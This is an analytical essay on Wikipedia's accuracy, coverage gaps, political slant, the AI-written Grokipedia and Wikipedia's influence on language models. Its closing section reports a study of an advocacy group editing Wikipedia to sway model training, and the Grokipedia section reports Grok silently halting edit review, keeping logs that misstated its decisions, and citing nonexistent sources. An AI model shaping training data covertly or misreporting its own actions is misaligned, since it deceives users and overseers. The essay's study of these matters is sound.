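Experts who have checked English Wikipedia have mostly found its facts right but its coverage uneven. Women, older events and little-known people are more likely to be missing. Some of the largest editions in other languages consist mainly of short articles written by software.

### The comparison with Britannica

In December 2005, the science journal Nature sent experts 50 pairs of articles, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which. In the 42 usable reviews, the experts listed 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, an average of about four per Wikipedia article and three per Britannica article. Only eight errors were serious, four in each encyclopedia. Wikipedia's worst article, on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, had 19 errors, some as minor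 as calling him the 14th child in his family when he was the 13th.

In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), Encyclopaedia Britannica demanded that Nature retract its comparison of Britannica with Wikipedia. It pointed out that Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies than Britannica by Nature's own count. One reviewer had received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and another had received passages from two articles joined together. Nature also hadn't checked the reviewers' claims.

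Nature (2006) refused to retract its comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica. Its staff had used excerpts from both encyclopedias to keep the lengths comparable, and because the reviewers didn't know which encyclopedia they were reading, their mistakes should have affected both equally. This answers the concern about reviewers' mistakes better than the concern about excerpts. A reviewer who sees only an introduction may report that something is missing when it appears later in the article, so if Britannica's articles lost more in the cutting, its real lead was larger than Nature reported. The comparison also covered only 42 science articles from 2005, so it is a poor guide to Wikipedia today.

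### Later checks by field

Nature's experts checked every detail of a few articles on important subjects, which are the articles that the most people read and correct. In *Wikipedia as a Data Source for Political Scientists*, Adam Brown (2011) instead checked one fact in many articles. Wikipedia had articles on 230 of the 246 major-party candidates who ran for US governor between 1998 and 2008, and all 230 gave the candidate's earlier political experience correctly. Wikipedia's figure for the margin of victory was wrong by more than one percentage point in only four of 155 races.

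Studies of medicine found a similar pattern. Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, listed what two German textbooks agreed on about 100 drugs, then looked for those statements in German Wikipedia. They found 83.8% of the statements and put accuracy at 99.7%. The paper defines accuracy as a share of all the textbook statements, but then it couldn't exceed completeness, so the figure must be a share of the statements Wikipedia covered. Lecturers judged most of the missing information unimportant for medical students. In a similar test of 50 drugs, English Wikipedia contained 93.1% of the statements. This method can't detect false claims that appear only in Wikipedia.

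A 2023 study of Wikipedia's articles on 100 chemotherapy drugs was much more critical. It rated nearly two-thirds of the articles poor because they lacked basics such as how to give the drug and when not to. An article from McGill University attributes the contrast partly to sampling and partly to researchers' disagreement about what Wikipedia should be. For example, Wikipedia's style guide discourages detailed dosing information, but a doctor would consider its absence a serious omission.

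Wikipedia can also be more complete than specialist writing, at least on subjects in the news. *Contrasting academic and lay press print coverage* compared sources on the Ebola outbreak of 2013 to 2016. Wikipedia covered 56.2% of the listed topics before the outbreak and 77.6% after it, while academic articles covered 45.1% on average. Brown found that Wikipedia's coverage of politics was also better for recent events. Every US governor's race in 2006 and 2010 had its own article, but only 36% of those in 1998 and 11% in 1986 did. Brown's counts are 15 years old, so volunteers may have filled some of those gaps since.

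### Contradictions and weak citations

Some errors can be found only by comparing Wikipedia's articles with one another. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 statements at random from English Wikipedia. A system built on a language model searched the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions and flagged 44 of the statements. People checked those and confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The true rate is probably at least 1.6% and could be well above 3.3%, because the system may have missed some contradictions.

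One table, for instance, dated the creation of a French dukedom to 1492, the year the duke was born, instead of 1515. In a separate collection of contradictions, over half involved numbers, and many of those were off by one. Contradictions were more common in articles on history than in those on mathematics or technology. The 3.3% figure is not an error rate, because one of two conflicting statements may be right and because it leaves out errors that no other article contradicts.

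These conflicts also affect tests of language models. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking test built from Wikipedia, 7.3% of the claims marked as supported conflict with other information in Wikipedia, so a model could lose marks for a correct answer.

Wikipedia's citations are less dependable than its verifiability policy suggests. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) checked 1,485 biographies, using only sentences that cite a freely accessible online source. About 27% of the claims in those sentences had no support in the source. Many of these claims may still be true, since the study excluded printed books and paywalled sources that could support them. GPT-4o-mini did most of the labelling. It agreed only moderately with the human annotators, about as well as they agreed with one another.

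Editors know about many of the missing citations. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (Sáez Trumper, 2026) reports that more than 550,000 English articles had at least one "citation needed" tag in September 2025. Citations that have become unreliable are harder to notice. When a journal retracts a paper that Wikipedia cites, the median time to correction is 3.68 years, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*.

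### Who edits, and who gets a biography

Volunteers choose what to write about, so their interests shape what Wikipedia covers. *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker, Al-Qrize and Al Sawadi, 2026) recorded the most active editors of a sample of articles between 2021 and 2025. In 14.2% of 800 cases, the editor publicly identified as female. Of the cases where the researchers could find a location, 67.9% involved editors in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan. The 14.2% excludes women who keep their gender private, but surveys have given similar figures.

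About a fifth of English Wikipedia's biographies are about women. Nobody has a complete list of the people who deserve an article, so the right share is hard to determine. Koren (2025), in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, argues that the gap is real but modest. Part of it is clearly historical, since women make up only 5% to 10% of the available biographies of people born in the 17th and 18th centuries, but about a quarter of Wikipedia's biographies of living people.

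### How the sourcing rule passes on gaps in publishing

Wikipedia's notability rule allows an article about a person only if several reliable, independent publications have covered them in some depth, so editors have nothing to cite for someone publishers ignored. The historian Michelle Moravec, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, considers this rule one cause of the gender gap, along with the shortage of women editors.

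Suppose 100 men and 100 women have done equally important work, but books and newspapers have covered 60 of the men and 30 of the women. Wikipedia requires such coverage, so editors who apply the rule fairly can write 60 articles about men and 30 about women, and women make up 33% of the biographies. If the editors take more interest in men, and write about 90% of the eligible men but 70% of the eligible women, they produce 54 articles about men and 21 about women, and the women's share falls to 28%. In this invented example, publishing causes most of the gap and the editors' preference widens it.

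Many Wikipedians reply that an encyclopedia can only reflect the published record. Dropping the rule would also make it easier for people to promote themselves or defame others. In 2005, an article falsely suggested that a former assistant to Senator Robert Kennedy might have been involved in Kennedy's assassination.

But the published record doesn't fully explain who gets a Wikipedia biography. *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) notes that Donna Strickland had no article when she won a share of the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physics, because editors had decided that a draft about her didn't show enough notability. The men who shared the prize had had articles since 2005. The paper also cites research in which the women on Wikipedia appeared in more language editions and more Google results than the men. This may mean that women had to be better known to get in, though both are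 rough measures of fame. In Germany, professors who network and use social media more are more likely to have a biography, according to a study reviewed in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper.

The gap can extend beyond Wikipedia's articles. Meta selected web pages for the first LLaMA by their resemblance to pages that Wikipedia cites, so subjects that those pages rarely cover may also have been scarcer in the rest of the model's training text.

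### Deletion debates

Any editor can nominate a published biography for deletion, which starts a public discussion of about a week. An administrator then carries out the result. Editors deleted and restored one biography three times, that of Clarice Phelps, a nuclear scientist who helped discover a chemical element.

Francesca Tripodi studied 22,174 biographies that editors nominated for deletion between 2017 and 2020. Women's biographies were more likely than men's to be nominated and more likely to be kept, which suggests that editors had misjudged many of these women. The Signpost (2021) objected that Tripodi hadn't controlled for other differences between the articles. The articles' age is an obvious candidate, because volunteers have written many of the women's biographies recently, and new articles tend to be short and attract more scrutiny.

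Huq and Ciampaglia followed nearly two million biographies from their creation until they were nominated for deletion or the study ended in November 2023. Editors nominated women's biographies sooner than men's but took longer to agree to delete them. They also merged or redirected women's biographies into men's more often than the reverse. This is stronger evidence that editors challenge women's biographies too readily than that they wrongly delete them. An earlier study found no systematic bias in deletion decisions between subjects that interest men and those that interest women.

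### What the volunteers have achieved

In 2015, volunteers founded Women in Red to write Wikipedia's missing biographies of women. The name refers to the red links Wikipedia shows when a page doesn't exist. WikiProject Women in Red reports that women were the subjects of 15.53% of English Wikipedia's biographies in October 2014, and 20.38% of about 2.1 million by June 2026.

The overall share of biographies about women changes slowly because it includes everything written in earlier years. In June 2024, 398,298 of 2,006,964 biographies were about women, according to Humaniki, a tool that counts biographies by gender. Compared with the 2026 numbers, these figures imply that about 29% of the biographies added in between were about women.

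The project has had a much larger effect on the coverage of biology professors. *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* (Dolan, 2026) reports a census of 5,825 biology professors at 146 leading American research universities. Of the women, 9.36% had an article, compared with 7.47% of the men. Men had been better covered until 2018. Women in Red's editors wrote 78 of the 163 biographies of these women created since 2015. Assuming nobody else would have written those 78, only 5.7% of the women would have an article without the project.

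The men who had articles had published more and been cited more than the women who had them, so men in this field may now need a stronger record to get an article. But professors at research universities leave plenty of published evidence. Women in Red can't add articles about women whom no publisher covered unless editors find overlooked sources, such as the 19th-century collections of short biographies that Smithsonian Magazine suggests.

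### Places

How well Wikipedia covers a place can depend on one or two interested people. Almost all the articles Brown found on governors' races before the 1990s were about California, Maine, Minnesota and South Carolina, where dedicated volunteers had worked back through the decades. Places with few editors are less likely to have such a volunteer, and most active editors live in rich countries.

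Article counts can hide gaps in Wikipedia's coverage. The edition in Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, has separate pages for 48 communities that all contain the same sentence, which gives only the community's district, Zabzugu. These pages would add 48 African places to a count, but a model would learn almost nothing about any of them.

### Filtering Wikipedia as if it were the web

That example comes from Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2026), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*. They ran every edition except English through filters that developers normally use on raw web pages.

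| Filter | Articles removed | Characters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a script the language doesn't use | 0.01% | 3.33% |
| Exact copies of another article | 1% | 0.16% |
| Near-copies of another article | 28.33% | 8.18% |
| All three | 29.36% | 11.68% |

To find near-copies, such filters compare the sets of short word sequences in two articles, *A* and *B*. Their similarity is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either, |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|. Tatariya and colleagues treated two articles as near-copies if their similarity was above 0.85. The filter removed a much larger share of the articles than of the text because most of the articles it removed are very short.

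Bots, programs that edit automatically, had written many of the lost articles. By one estimate, bots wrote 99% of the articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and 68% of those in Swedish. Cebuano Wikipedia, one of the largest editions with 6.1 million articles, lost 80% of them. Swedish lost 47%, Vietnamese 58% and Dutch 35%. These four editions alone lost about 7.6 million articles.

Other pages were placeholders. Removing exact copies eliminated almost 60% of the articles in Yorùbá Wikipedia, many of which contained a single word meaning "reference". The script filter caught articles with text in the wrong script, such as an Assamese article on Alexander Fleming that was mostly pasted English.

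The researchers then grouped the editions into four tiers by how much of their text and how many of their articles survived, with Tier 1 losing the least. An edition's size was a poor predictor of its tier. Arabic was in Tier 2, Swedish and Vietnamese were in Tier 3 and Cebuano was in Tier 4, while 113 editions in languages with very little digital text were in Tier 1.

Tatariya and colleagues take this as a sign that dedicated volunteers look after those small editions. That may often be right, but the filters detect only repetition and foreign scripts. An edition full of clumsy machine translation or false statements could also reach Tier 1 if its articles differed enough from one another. A high tier also does not mean that an edition agrees with the others. Editors write each edition independently, and *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues,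 2025) found that tables on the same subject contradict one another across languages.

Tatariya and colleagues checked whether the removed text had any value by training small models in 50 languages, with and without it, and testing how well the models sorted texts by topic. Most scores changed by less than five points out of 100. Removing the same amount of text at random did more damage, so the filters had mostly removed text that the models didn't need. The Cebuano model improved by 12%, while the Acehnese model got worse by about as much, probably because the Acehnese Wikipedia had only 13,000 articles and the filters removed over half of them.

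Filtering helped more when the team further trained XLM-R, an existing multilingual model. Results improved for most languages below Tier 1, including Acehnese, perhaps because a model already trained on other languages needs less text in a new one. In a third experiment, with a single model for 100 languages, filtering made little difference. None of these models was a chatbot, so the results don't show how much the bot-written pages affect chatbots.

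### Whether Wikipedia is sanitised

Wikipedia has no rule against offensive subjects. Its articles on massacres give methods and death tolls, and its articles on slurs print the words. Editors do remove hateful pages. Huq and Ciampaglia list hate content among the grounds for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion.

Some people edit particular articles to make the subject look better. In 2006, Wikipedia's administrators found that congressional staff had been removing unflattering material from their employers' biographies.

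A model trained on Wikipedia's articles about massacres and slurs learns their tone as well as the facts. Wikipedia's editors attribute a racist theory to the people who held it and usually report that scholars rejected it, so the model will tend to add a rebuttal when it describes such a theory.

A model trained only on Wikipedia would learn much less about how people abuse one another. Wikipedia's articles rarely address anyone as "you", and they don't threaten or mock. The model could explain that antisemites put triple parentheses around Jewish names, yet fail to recognize them in a comment. It would have seen few insults made of ordinary words, such as telling someone to go back where they came from. Wikipedia also requires reliable published sources, so the model would learn nothing about an atrocity that no such source had reported.

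A model may not keep Wikipedia's neutral tone when a user writes in a different one. In tests by Gehman and colleagues, CTRL often wrote something toxic while imitating Wikipedia, even when given harmless prompts from the web.

### Machine-written text

The bot-written pages in Cebuano are easy to spot because they repeat a template, but a chatbot's articles can all be different and look well researched. As of 2026, Wikipedia does not allow AI to edit articles directly. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that co-founder Jimmy Wales told the news agency AFP in June that newer models invent less than older ones but the problem is still "very, very bad". Wales would accept AI agents that alert editors to news they might otherwise miss.

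Keeping AI agents out of Wikipedia doesn't stop people from pasting in chatbot text. Volunteers would have to check the cited sources to find an invented claim, and Walden and colleagues' results suggest that volunteers already miss many unsupported claims.

Small editions are probably the most vulnerable, because they have few editors to check new text. Volunteers already use translation software to add articles, and some of its mistakes remain. Models then learn the language partly from those pages, and people may use the models to translate more articles. The errors can also affect which web pages a developer collects. CCNet's language identification tool was trained on Wikipedia, so if an edition is badly written, the tool may select similar writing elsewhere and miss pages by fluent speakers.

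AI can also help editors find mistakes. Eight experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour when they used Semnani and colleagues' contradiction finder. Sáez Trumper's system predicts which sentences need a citation in ten language editions. It is meant first for outside organisations that reuse Wikipedia, and a developer could use it to leave poorly sourced articles out of training data.

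Both tools still need volunteers to make the corrections. Wales said that visits by people had fallen by 8% while visits by AI bots had grown. Wikipedia's editors come from its readers, so if more people get its contents from chatbots, there may be fewer volunteers to correct the articles that the chatbots rely on.

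## Is Wikipedia politically neutral, and does its slant reach the models?

Most measurements find that English Wikipedia's coverage of American politics leans slightly left. They can't show how much of the lean comes from its editors and how much from the sources and events they describe. Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched as a less biased alternative, did worse in two large comparisons of politicians' biographies. Partisan training text can shift a small model's politics, but nobody has traced a commercial chatbot's views to Wikipedia.

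### Counting the parties' phrases

In *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), the economists Greenstein and Zhu made the first large measurement of Wikipedia's political slant. They used a list of 1,000 phrases that one American party had favoured over the other in Congress in 2005, such as "estate tax" for Democrats and "death tax" for Republicans. An article got a negative score if its phrases were mostly Democratic and a positive score if they were mostly Republican.

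Greenstein and Zhu found 70,668 articles on US politics in a copy of Wikipedia from January 2011, but only 40% contained any of the phrases. Those articles averaged −0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.28, so they typically differed from the average by much more than the average differed from zero. If the other 60% count as neutral, the average for all the articles is about −0.04. The researchers left open whether an article without the phrases is neutral or impossible to measure this way.

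Some of the scores reflect an article's subject more than its slant. Articles on civil rights averaged −0.16, but "civil rights" is one of the phrases, and a history of the civil rights movement can hardly avoid it. Greenstein and Zhu limited the weight of the most extreme phrases, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Articles on abortion, foreign policy and war averaged close to zero, and those on trade leaned slightly Republican.

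The average lean shrank from −0.53 in 2002 to −0.07 in 2010, mainly because newer articles were closer to the middle. Most individual articles changed little over those years.

*Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018), a later paper by the same researchers, compared 3,918 Wikipedia articles from 2012 with Encyclopaedia Britannica's articles on the same subjects. Wikipedia's articles leaned more towards the Democrats and were generally further from zero, the neutral score. But they were more than twice as long, which gave them more room for the phrases used to measure slant. About 73% of them contained at least one such phrase, compared with 34% of Britannica's, and an article with none scores zero however slanted it is. Per word, Wikipedia leaned less to the left than Britannica. Articles with more revisions also tended to be closer to neutral, though doubling the number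 of revisions was associated with a fall in bias of only 0.01.

These studies describe Wikipedia as it was well over a decade ago. They also measure slant by vocabulary, so they can miss it in an article that avoids every phrase on the list but leaves out half of an argument.

### Sentiment towards politicians

In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, Rozado (2024) measured how positively or negatively Wikipedia mentions people and organisations. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published the report, which covers 1,628 names and terms, including members of Congress, Western prime ministers, journalists and news outlets. Rozado sampled up to about 200 paragraphs for each and used GPT-3.5 to label the mentions as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), which produced about 175,000 labels.

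On average, Wikipedia articles mentioned right-leaning American politicians, judges, journalists and news outlets, as well as right-leaning Western prime ministers, more negatively than their left-leaning counterparts. Rozado calls the tendency mild to moderate. There was no meaningful gap for British members of Parliament or American think tanks, which suggests that Wikipedia's editors do not always write more harshly about conservatives.

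Rozado confirmed that "compassion" scored well and "Joseph Goebbels" badly, but apparently never compared GPT-3.5's labels with human ones, as Bayer (2024) points out in a review also titled *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* Some of the labels look odd. For example, GPT-3.5 labelled a mention of the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank, as positive in a paragraph that lists the board seats a former politician took up in 2021 and mentions at the end that she is a fellow of the institute.

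Bayer also questions Rozado's assumption that a neutral encyclopedia would show equal sentiment towards left and right. Under Wikipedia's policy, editors should reflect what reliable sources have published. Eight of the ten groups of people and organisations in the study are also American, so Rozado is judging an international encyclopedia mostly by one country's politics. Jimmy Wales raised this problem in 2006, when he suggested that Wikipedia's editors were slightly more liberal than Americans because English speakers around the world are.

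Whether someone is on the left or the right can also be a poor guide to how Wikipedia treats them. Tony Abbott and Scott Morrison both led Australia's main conservative party, but among the Western leaders, Abbott had the most negative score and Morrison was roughly tied for the most positive.

### Bias or uneven facts

A gap in sentiment between parties can arise even if every article is fair. Suppose two parties have 100 legislators each, and courts have convicted 5 from the first party and 15 from the second. An encyclopedia gives each legislator one paragraph, and a program scores a paragraph −1 if it reports a conviction and 0 otherwise. The average scores are −0.05 for the first party and −0.15 for the second, and editors could close the gap only by hiding some convictions or inventing others.

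But the scores would be the same if courts had convicted 15 legislators from each party and the editors had left out ten of the first party's convictions. Someone would have to check the court records to find out which had happened.

Sentiment scores are more useful for comparing closely matched texts, such as an article and the sources it cites. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (NPOV means "neutral point of view"). Four of the five authors work for the Wikimedia Foundation. If an article is harsher than its sources, the editors are probably responsible. If it matches them, any slant comes from the sources or from the editors' choice of sources.

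Wikipedia's critics have a better case about that choice. AllSides, which rates the political slant of American news outlets, lists a 2018 analysis that found that the outlets Wikipedia cites most are mainly left-wing. But such analyses cover only part of what Wikipedia cites. Johnson, Liou and colleagues describe a study of 29 million citations that could match only 16.6% of them to a political slant score. They also point out that a biased source can be reliable. A government's press office gives only the government's side, but it is a good source for the government's position.

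Slant can also come from which articles exist, and a program that scores one article at a time will miss it. If Wikipedia had careful articles on every scandal in one party but on few of the other's, the collection would be slanted even if each article were neutral. Research on English Wikipedia's coverage of US politics has attributed more of its slant to gaps like these than to the wording of existing articles.

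### The dispute over who counts as reliable

Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Wales in 2001, has accused it of abandoning neutrality for a liberal, establishment point of view. In autumn 2025, he proposed nine reforms, including abolishing source blacklists and allowing competing articles on the same subject. Musk has called Wikipedia "Wokepedia". In a post quoted in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), he complained that it becomes "an extension of legacy media propaganda" by accepting established media as valid sources.

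Republican lawmakers pursued similar complaints. In August 2025, James Comer and Nancy Mace of the House Oversight Committee asked the Wikimedia Foundation for records about organised attempts to manipulate articles, including information identifying editors Wikipedia had disciplined. In October, Senator Ted Cruz said in a letter to the foundation that Wikipedia's ratings of sources favoured left-wing outlets.

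The foundation responds to such complaints by saying that it doesn't write Wikipedia. Volunteers set and apply the content rules, and the foundation intervenes directly only in rare cases involving the law or someone's safety. The volunteers' ratings of news sources are less one-sided than the critics suggest. For example, English Wikipedia's editors consider HuffPost, a left-leaning outlet, reliable on most subjects but not on politics.

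An argument between Wales and other Wikipedians best shows the difficulty. In November 2025, the opening of Wikipedia's article "Gaza genocide" stated as fact that Israel was committing genocide. Wales argued on the article's discussion page that Wikipedia shouldn't make this claim in its own voice because it was highly contested. He wanted the article to open by reporting that various governments, organisations and legal bodies had either described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description.

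Many editors disagreed. A United Nations commission of inquiry had concluded in September 2025 that Israel was committing genocide, and the International Association of Genocide Scholars had recently passed a resolution to the same effect. Israel and the United States rejected the charge, and the International Court of Justice had not yet ruled on it. The editors argued that Wikipedia weighs viewpoints by their support in reliable sources, and that government denials shouldn't count as much as the work of scholars and investigators.

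Both sides could appeal to the neutrality policy, under which editors should not state seriously contested claims as facts, but also should not give a minority view the same weight as the majority's. They disagreed about whose disagreement makes a claim "seriously contested". The genocide claim plainly was if governments count, but much less so if only scholars and human rights investigators do.

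Phrase counts and sentiment scores could not have settled this, since both openings contain the word "genocide" and both would look negative. The difference could matter a good deal for a language model, which may assert that Israel committed genocide if it learns from the first version, but may describe a dispute if it learns from the second.

### Grokipedia's first articles

If Wikipedia's slant comes from its volunteers and the sources they prefer, a different curator might do better. Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles generated by its language model, Grok. Musk promised it would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy".

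Much of Grokipedia's launch text closely followed Wikipedia's. *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes heavy overlap with Wikipedia and less careful sourcing. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) collected 99.8% of the launch articles. It also cites an earlier review of about 1,800 of the most edited subjects on Wikipedia, which found Grokipedia's versions highly derivative.

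Because Grokipedia copied from Wikipedia, it started with much of whatever slant Wikipedia had. Vlahos and colleagues summarise research finding that the two differ most on political and controversial subjects, which are also where Grokipedia relies most on unreliable sources.

Some of the added material was false. Savage (2026), in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, describes an entry that got the biographical facts right but included conservative criticism based on articles that don't exist and events that never happened. The Intercept (2025) objected to Grokipedia's entry on the AfD, a German far-right party, because it cast doubt on the agency that protects Germany's constitution.

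### The audit of 1,394 politicians

Examples like these can't show whether Grokipedia is more slanted overall. Vlahos and colleagues therefore compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians from around the world who served in government between 2016 and 2023. They used existing expert ratings to place each politician's party on nine scales, including economic policy, immigration and gay rights.

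They then asked four language models, including Grok, to rate every article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). All four rated Wikipedia's articles neutral more often than Grokipedia's.

| Judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 34.7% | 15.2% |
| Grok | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| Mistral | 86.7% | 79.2% |
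| DeepSeek | 89.7% | 84.1% |

The average gap is 9 percentage points, but Claude accounts for much of it. The other three judges average just under 6.

Politicians' views affected their ratings more on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. On Grokipedia, the average rating rose by 0.22 points for each standard deviation a politician moved to the economic right, towards less regulation and a smaller welfare state, and fell by about 0.10 for each standard deviation towards support for gay rights. On Wikipedia, economic views made no significant difference, and the same shift towards support for gay rights raised the rating by 0.08. The audit therefore found a small liberal lean in Wikipedia, but only on social questions.

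Vlahos and colleagues report that ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% of the variation in Wikipedia's. Both figures overstate ideology's effect, because the calculation also included differences in how strict the four judges were.

Even Grok rated its own encyclopedia less neutral than Wikipedia, though by a difference of only 62 articles. Vlahos and colleagues take this as evidence that the slant is in the articles rather than the judges. But Grok probably learned from Wikipedia what neutral writing looks like, as most commercial models have, and all four judges may prefer Wikipedia's style. The definition of neutrality in the instructions also came from Wikipedia's policy. When the researchers removed it and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same, so the definition had little effect.

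All four judges gave the same rating to only 24% of articles, and nobody has compared their ratings with human ratings, so the size of the result is less believable than its direction.

### A wider political spectrum

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a different method to compare Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the writer supported conservatives and the probability that the writer supported liberals. A biography's lean is the average difference between the two. In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography was further to the right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats.

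To explain this, Koch and Posztos used a score that political scientists calculate from votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal members to +1 for the most conservative. They had it for 1,022 of the politicians. As politicians became more conservative, the lean of their biographies rose about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. In November, the gap between the two encyclopedias was roughly:

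shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A politician with a score of 0.6 therefore moves 0.20 to the right, and one with a score of −0.6 moves 0.07 to the left. A politician at about −0.3, well on the Democratic side, doesn't move. Koch and Posztos's formula moves even a politician exactly in the middle to the right, which suggests that Grokipedia both stretches the political spectrum and somewhat favours Republicans. They conclude that it stretches the spectrum without favouring a party.

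The classifier can't distinguish describing a politician's views from sharing them. Wikipedia reports that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law against most abortions, and Grokipedia's version begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier's estimate that the author supports conservatives rose from almost 0 for Wikipedia's sentence to almost 1 for Grokipedia's. "Pro-life" is the movement's own name for itself, so the wording is a little sympathetic, but it also describes DeWine fairly. Some of Grokipedia's stretching may occur because it includes more about what politicians believe.

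Koch and Posztos also looked for signs that Grokipedia served its owner's interests. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for those in similar races without its money. The difference could easily be due to chance, and with only 58 politicians the test could have missed a modest effect.

### Five months without updates

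Readers can't edit Grokipedia, but they can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. By early 2026, Grok was also making most of the suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

Grok stopped ruling on suggested edits to Grokipedia around 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages and found that Grok had neither accepted nor rejected a suggestion in over three months, leaving 13,002 waiting. Several users had suggested adding that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, went public in June, but Grokipedia still didn't mention it. About 480 pages had archived copies from before and after 24 April, and their text was unchanged.

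The public record of earlier decisions was unreliable too. Grokipedia seems to have rewritten its articles in bulk in March, and afterwards its log showed many accepted suggestions as rejected. In several cases the articles contained the changes that the log showed as rejected.

CHIP Online reported in *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) that Grok had started checking pages and handling suggestions again by the end of September. The restart apparently did not change the slant. For the politicians whom Koch and Posztos had measured in February, the average shifts in November were almost the same as before.

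Anyone who dislikes the "Gaza genocide" article can read the editors' arguments and see who changed what. Only experienced editors can change the article, but others can request changes on its discussion page. Grokipedia's users couldn't find out why their corrections had gone unanswered. A new curator can replace one set of biases with another, and Grokipedia's readers also lost most of the ways to contest them.

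### Partisan text and small models

Rozado looked for signs that models absorb political slant from Wikipedia. He compared two sets of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how terms are used, with similar numbers for terms used in similar ways. He made one set from Wikipedia and took the other from OpenAI, then measured how closely each set associated political names with positive and negative words. The associations in the two sets had a mild to moderate correlation.

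That is weak evidence that Wikipedia influenced the models, because OpenAI's models also learned from news sites, books and forums, many of which describe the same politicians in the same terms. Rozado acknowledges that something else could have shaped both Wikipedia and the models.

A controlled experiment in *From Pretraining Data to Political Biases* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) is more informative. The researchers further trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections: news articles and Reddit posts, each from the left, the centre and the right. They then tested the models' agreement with 62 political statements. The models generally moved towards the politics of the text they were trained on, though most of the shifts were small.

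The researchers next trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. They were about equally accurate overall but made different mistakes. Versions trained on left-wing text tended to be better at recognising hatred of groups such as Black and gay people, while those trained on right-wing text tended to be better at recognising hatred of white people and men. A developer who builds a harm filter on a slanted model could therefore pass the slant on to every model trained on the filtered text.

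Feng and colleagues chose openly partisan text, whereas Wikipedia is much more varied and has a mild measured lean. They also used small models without post-training. Rozado notes that base models don't appear to have strong political preferences but that the same models do after post-training, although base models are hard to test. If that is right, most of a chatbot's political lean comes from the people who write and rate its sample answers.

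### Editing Wikipedia to influence models

Some campaigners hope to influence models by editing Wikipedia. Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group, made 125 additions about animal welfare to articles on companies, politicians and institutions such as McDonald's and the African Development Bank. In 2026, researchers tested whether text like this changes a model. They wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what a supermarket's animal welfare policy is, and 90 other questions about the same organisations and people.

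For the first test, they paired 36 of the additions with other passages from the same articles. They calculated how training on each passage and each question would change the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, and treated a passage as influential if the two changes were similar. The additions made up 68% of the five most influential passages for questions about animal welfare, and about half for the other questions, as expected by chance.

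For the second, they trained a model with about a billion parameters on 236 texts, half of them from articles the group had edited, and estimated how its predictions would change if each text were missing. The ten texts that most influenced its predictions on the animal welfare questions all came from the group. Additions with specific dates and commitments, such as a restaurant chain's promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, most consistently ranked highest.

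The third test compared how well models predicted each kind of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Text | Original model | Trained on the additions | Trained on other Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare additions | 11.9 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| Other Wikipedia text | 15.5 | 16.1 | 11.4 |

The researchers conclude that a small editing campaign can shape how models treat a subject. But their third test apparently used the same texts for training and testing, so it mostly shows that a model gets better at predicting text it has already seen. None of the tests examined a model's values or what a chatbot says in conversation.

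The bigger problem is scale. In the second test, the group's text was half of the training material. If the 125 additions average 200 tokens, they total 25,000 tokens. Even if a developer repeated Wikipedia four times, the additions would make up only one part in 100 million of a 10-trillion-token collection.

The researchers argue that the effect would persist because large models memorise more, and because news reports and company statements repeat the same facts elsewhere on the web. They estimate that it would be only two to five times weaker in a leading commercial model. This estimate seems far too optimistic, and the second argument partly undermines their case, since the Wikipedia edits matter less if a model can learn the same facts from news reports.

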